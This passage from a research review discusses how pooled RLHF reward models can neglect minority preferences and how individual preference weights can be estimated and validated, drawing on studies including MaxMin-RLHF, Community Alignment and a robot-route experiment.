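Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analysed this kind of pooling for reward models in general. They show that with unlimited data, the fitted choice probabilities are the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the answers. They also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of any one group. The bound grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are, and it includes a factor of 1 minus the group's share, which is 0.8 for a group that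 supplies 20% of the answers and 0.2 for one that supplies 80%.

In their demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care about sentiment. A language model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. A weak KL penalty makes this outcome more likely. In the second row of the table, the more helpful response leads by only 1.1 in the pooled total, but training at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds over the other response by more than 50,000. The minority, which supplies a fifth of the answers, almost never gets the response it prefers.

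Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning several reward models from the unlabelled answers, then training for the worst-off group. The groups are much easier to find if people answer more than once, because single answers from different people can't show whether each person consistently favours one objective. In the example with two people, someone who judges two pairs like the first will favour the same objective both times with probability 0.85, compared with 0.5 if everybody had equal weights.

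Public data often have too few answers per person to measure how weights differ between people. Caoui's dataset has about 242,000 votes from 165,000 users or sessions, an average of 1.5 each, and the 2025 votes can't be linked across sessions. Caoui still estimates that tastes vary significantly, mainly in matters of style such as verbosity and tone, but with so few votes per person the estimate must depend heavily on the assumed form of the model.

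### Fitting one person's weights

One person won't answer thousands of comparisons, so estimates of their weights are imprecise. If there are two objectives, and the options differ by 2 on each in opposite directions, 20 answers give a standard error of about 0.11 on each weight. The error is larger with more objectives. The usual solution is to start from the population's weights and adjust them using the person's answers.

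Suppose the weight on helpfulness averages 0.5 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one person's answers point to 0.8. An estimate that combines the population average with that person's answers is about 0.63 after 5 answers and 0.73 after 20. Estimates for people with unusual weights are therefore poor at first, but the method avoids extreme weights based on a handful of choices.

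Movva and colleagues applied this idea to the Community Alignment dataset, which records who made each choice. They first measured how much each feature's coefficient varies between annotators. Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, where the coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.42, almost twice that of the next feature. Most annotators strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

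They then estimated the population's coefficients from the less active half of the annotators and adjusted the coefficient on paragraphs for each of the more active annotators, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. With 16, changing this single coefficient raised AUC on the person's remaining conversations slightly, by 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those in which the responses differed most on this feature worked better than choosing at random. Movva and colleagues deliberately adjusted only formatting, because fitting political features to each user could create echo chambers.

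Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, estimated ten weights for each person from 20 choices. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 people chose films. A language model had proposed the ten qualities to be weighted, such as privacy and social harmony for the dilemmas and emotional depth and suspense for the films. The researchers penalised large weights in the fit and tested it by predicting each choice from the same person's other choices.

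Fits with the named qualities were more accurate than fits with ten random directions in the same text embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. As people made more choices, accuracy rose steadily with the named qualities but barely rose with the random directions. A short list of sensible objectives therefore noticeably improves accuracy when answers are scarce.

After each choice, some participants also saw what the model had inferred about them and could correct it. Letting them keep or delete these inferences raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas, but the change for films (−0.7 points) was indistinguishable from zero. Letting them move the inferences along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love" added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when participants had made only a few choices.

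It's unclear how well this applies to comparing a chatbot's answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also generated 15 qualities for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test them on people. These qualities captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and they overlapped more.

### Good predictions and correct weights

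Most of these studies test whether the weights predict choices, not whether they are right. When objectives are correlated or missing, the weights can predict choices well and still be badly wrong.

Asking people whether they recognise themselves in the weights can be a poor test of how well the weights predict their choices. In the film experiment, participants who had kept or deleted the model's inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, although it predicted their choices no better. People may like a description more because they helped to write it.

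Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could use them as a more independent check. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation matched at least one of the features on which the two responses differed, compared with 33% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the choice of features but doesn't test the size of their weights, and the explanations have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

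Hwang and colleagues did compare fitted weights with known ones. They described situations to people, such as a robot searching a house at night while a child sleeps, and experts wrote down suitable weights for five objectives. People then chose between the robot's routes with the situation in mind. The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they have no objective in common:

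| Kind of comparison | Number of comparisons | Similarity to the experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single routes | 20 | 0.356 |
| Single routes | 50 | 0.358 |
| Single routes | 500 | 0.897 |
| Groups of two routes | 25 | 0.935 |

The first two results are worse than they look, because equal weights on five objectives have a similarity of at least 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 to any permitted set of weights. After 50 comparisons of single routes, the developer would have done better by weighting all objectives equally than by using the answers.

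The 0.897 is also less impressive than it seems, because a fit can score well just by putting all the weight on the most important objective. For example, if the true weights are 2/3 and 1/3, putting everything on the first gives a similarity of 0.89. Hwang and colleagues report an index of how concentrated the weights are, and it was 0.800 for all the fits to single routes. An ordinary Gini index, the standard measure of inequality, reaches 0.8 for five weights only when one is 1 and the rest are 0. If their index works the same way, these fits put all the weight on one objective, as a regression without a scale tends to do when people choose consistently. Comparing groups of two routes gave less concentrated weights, with an index of 0.657, and the highest similarity.
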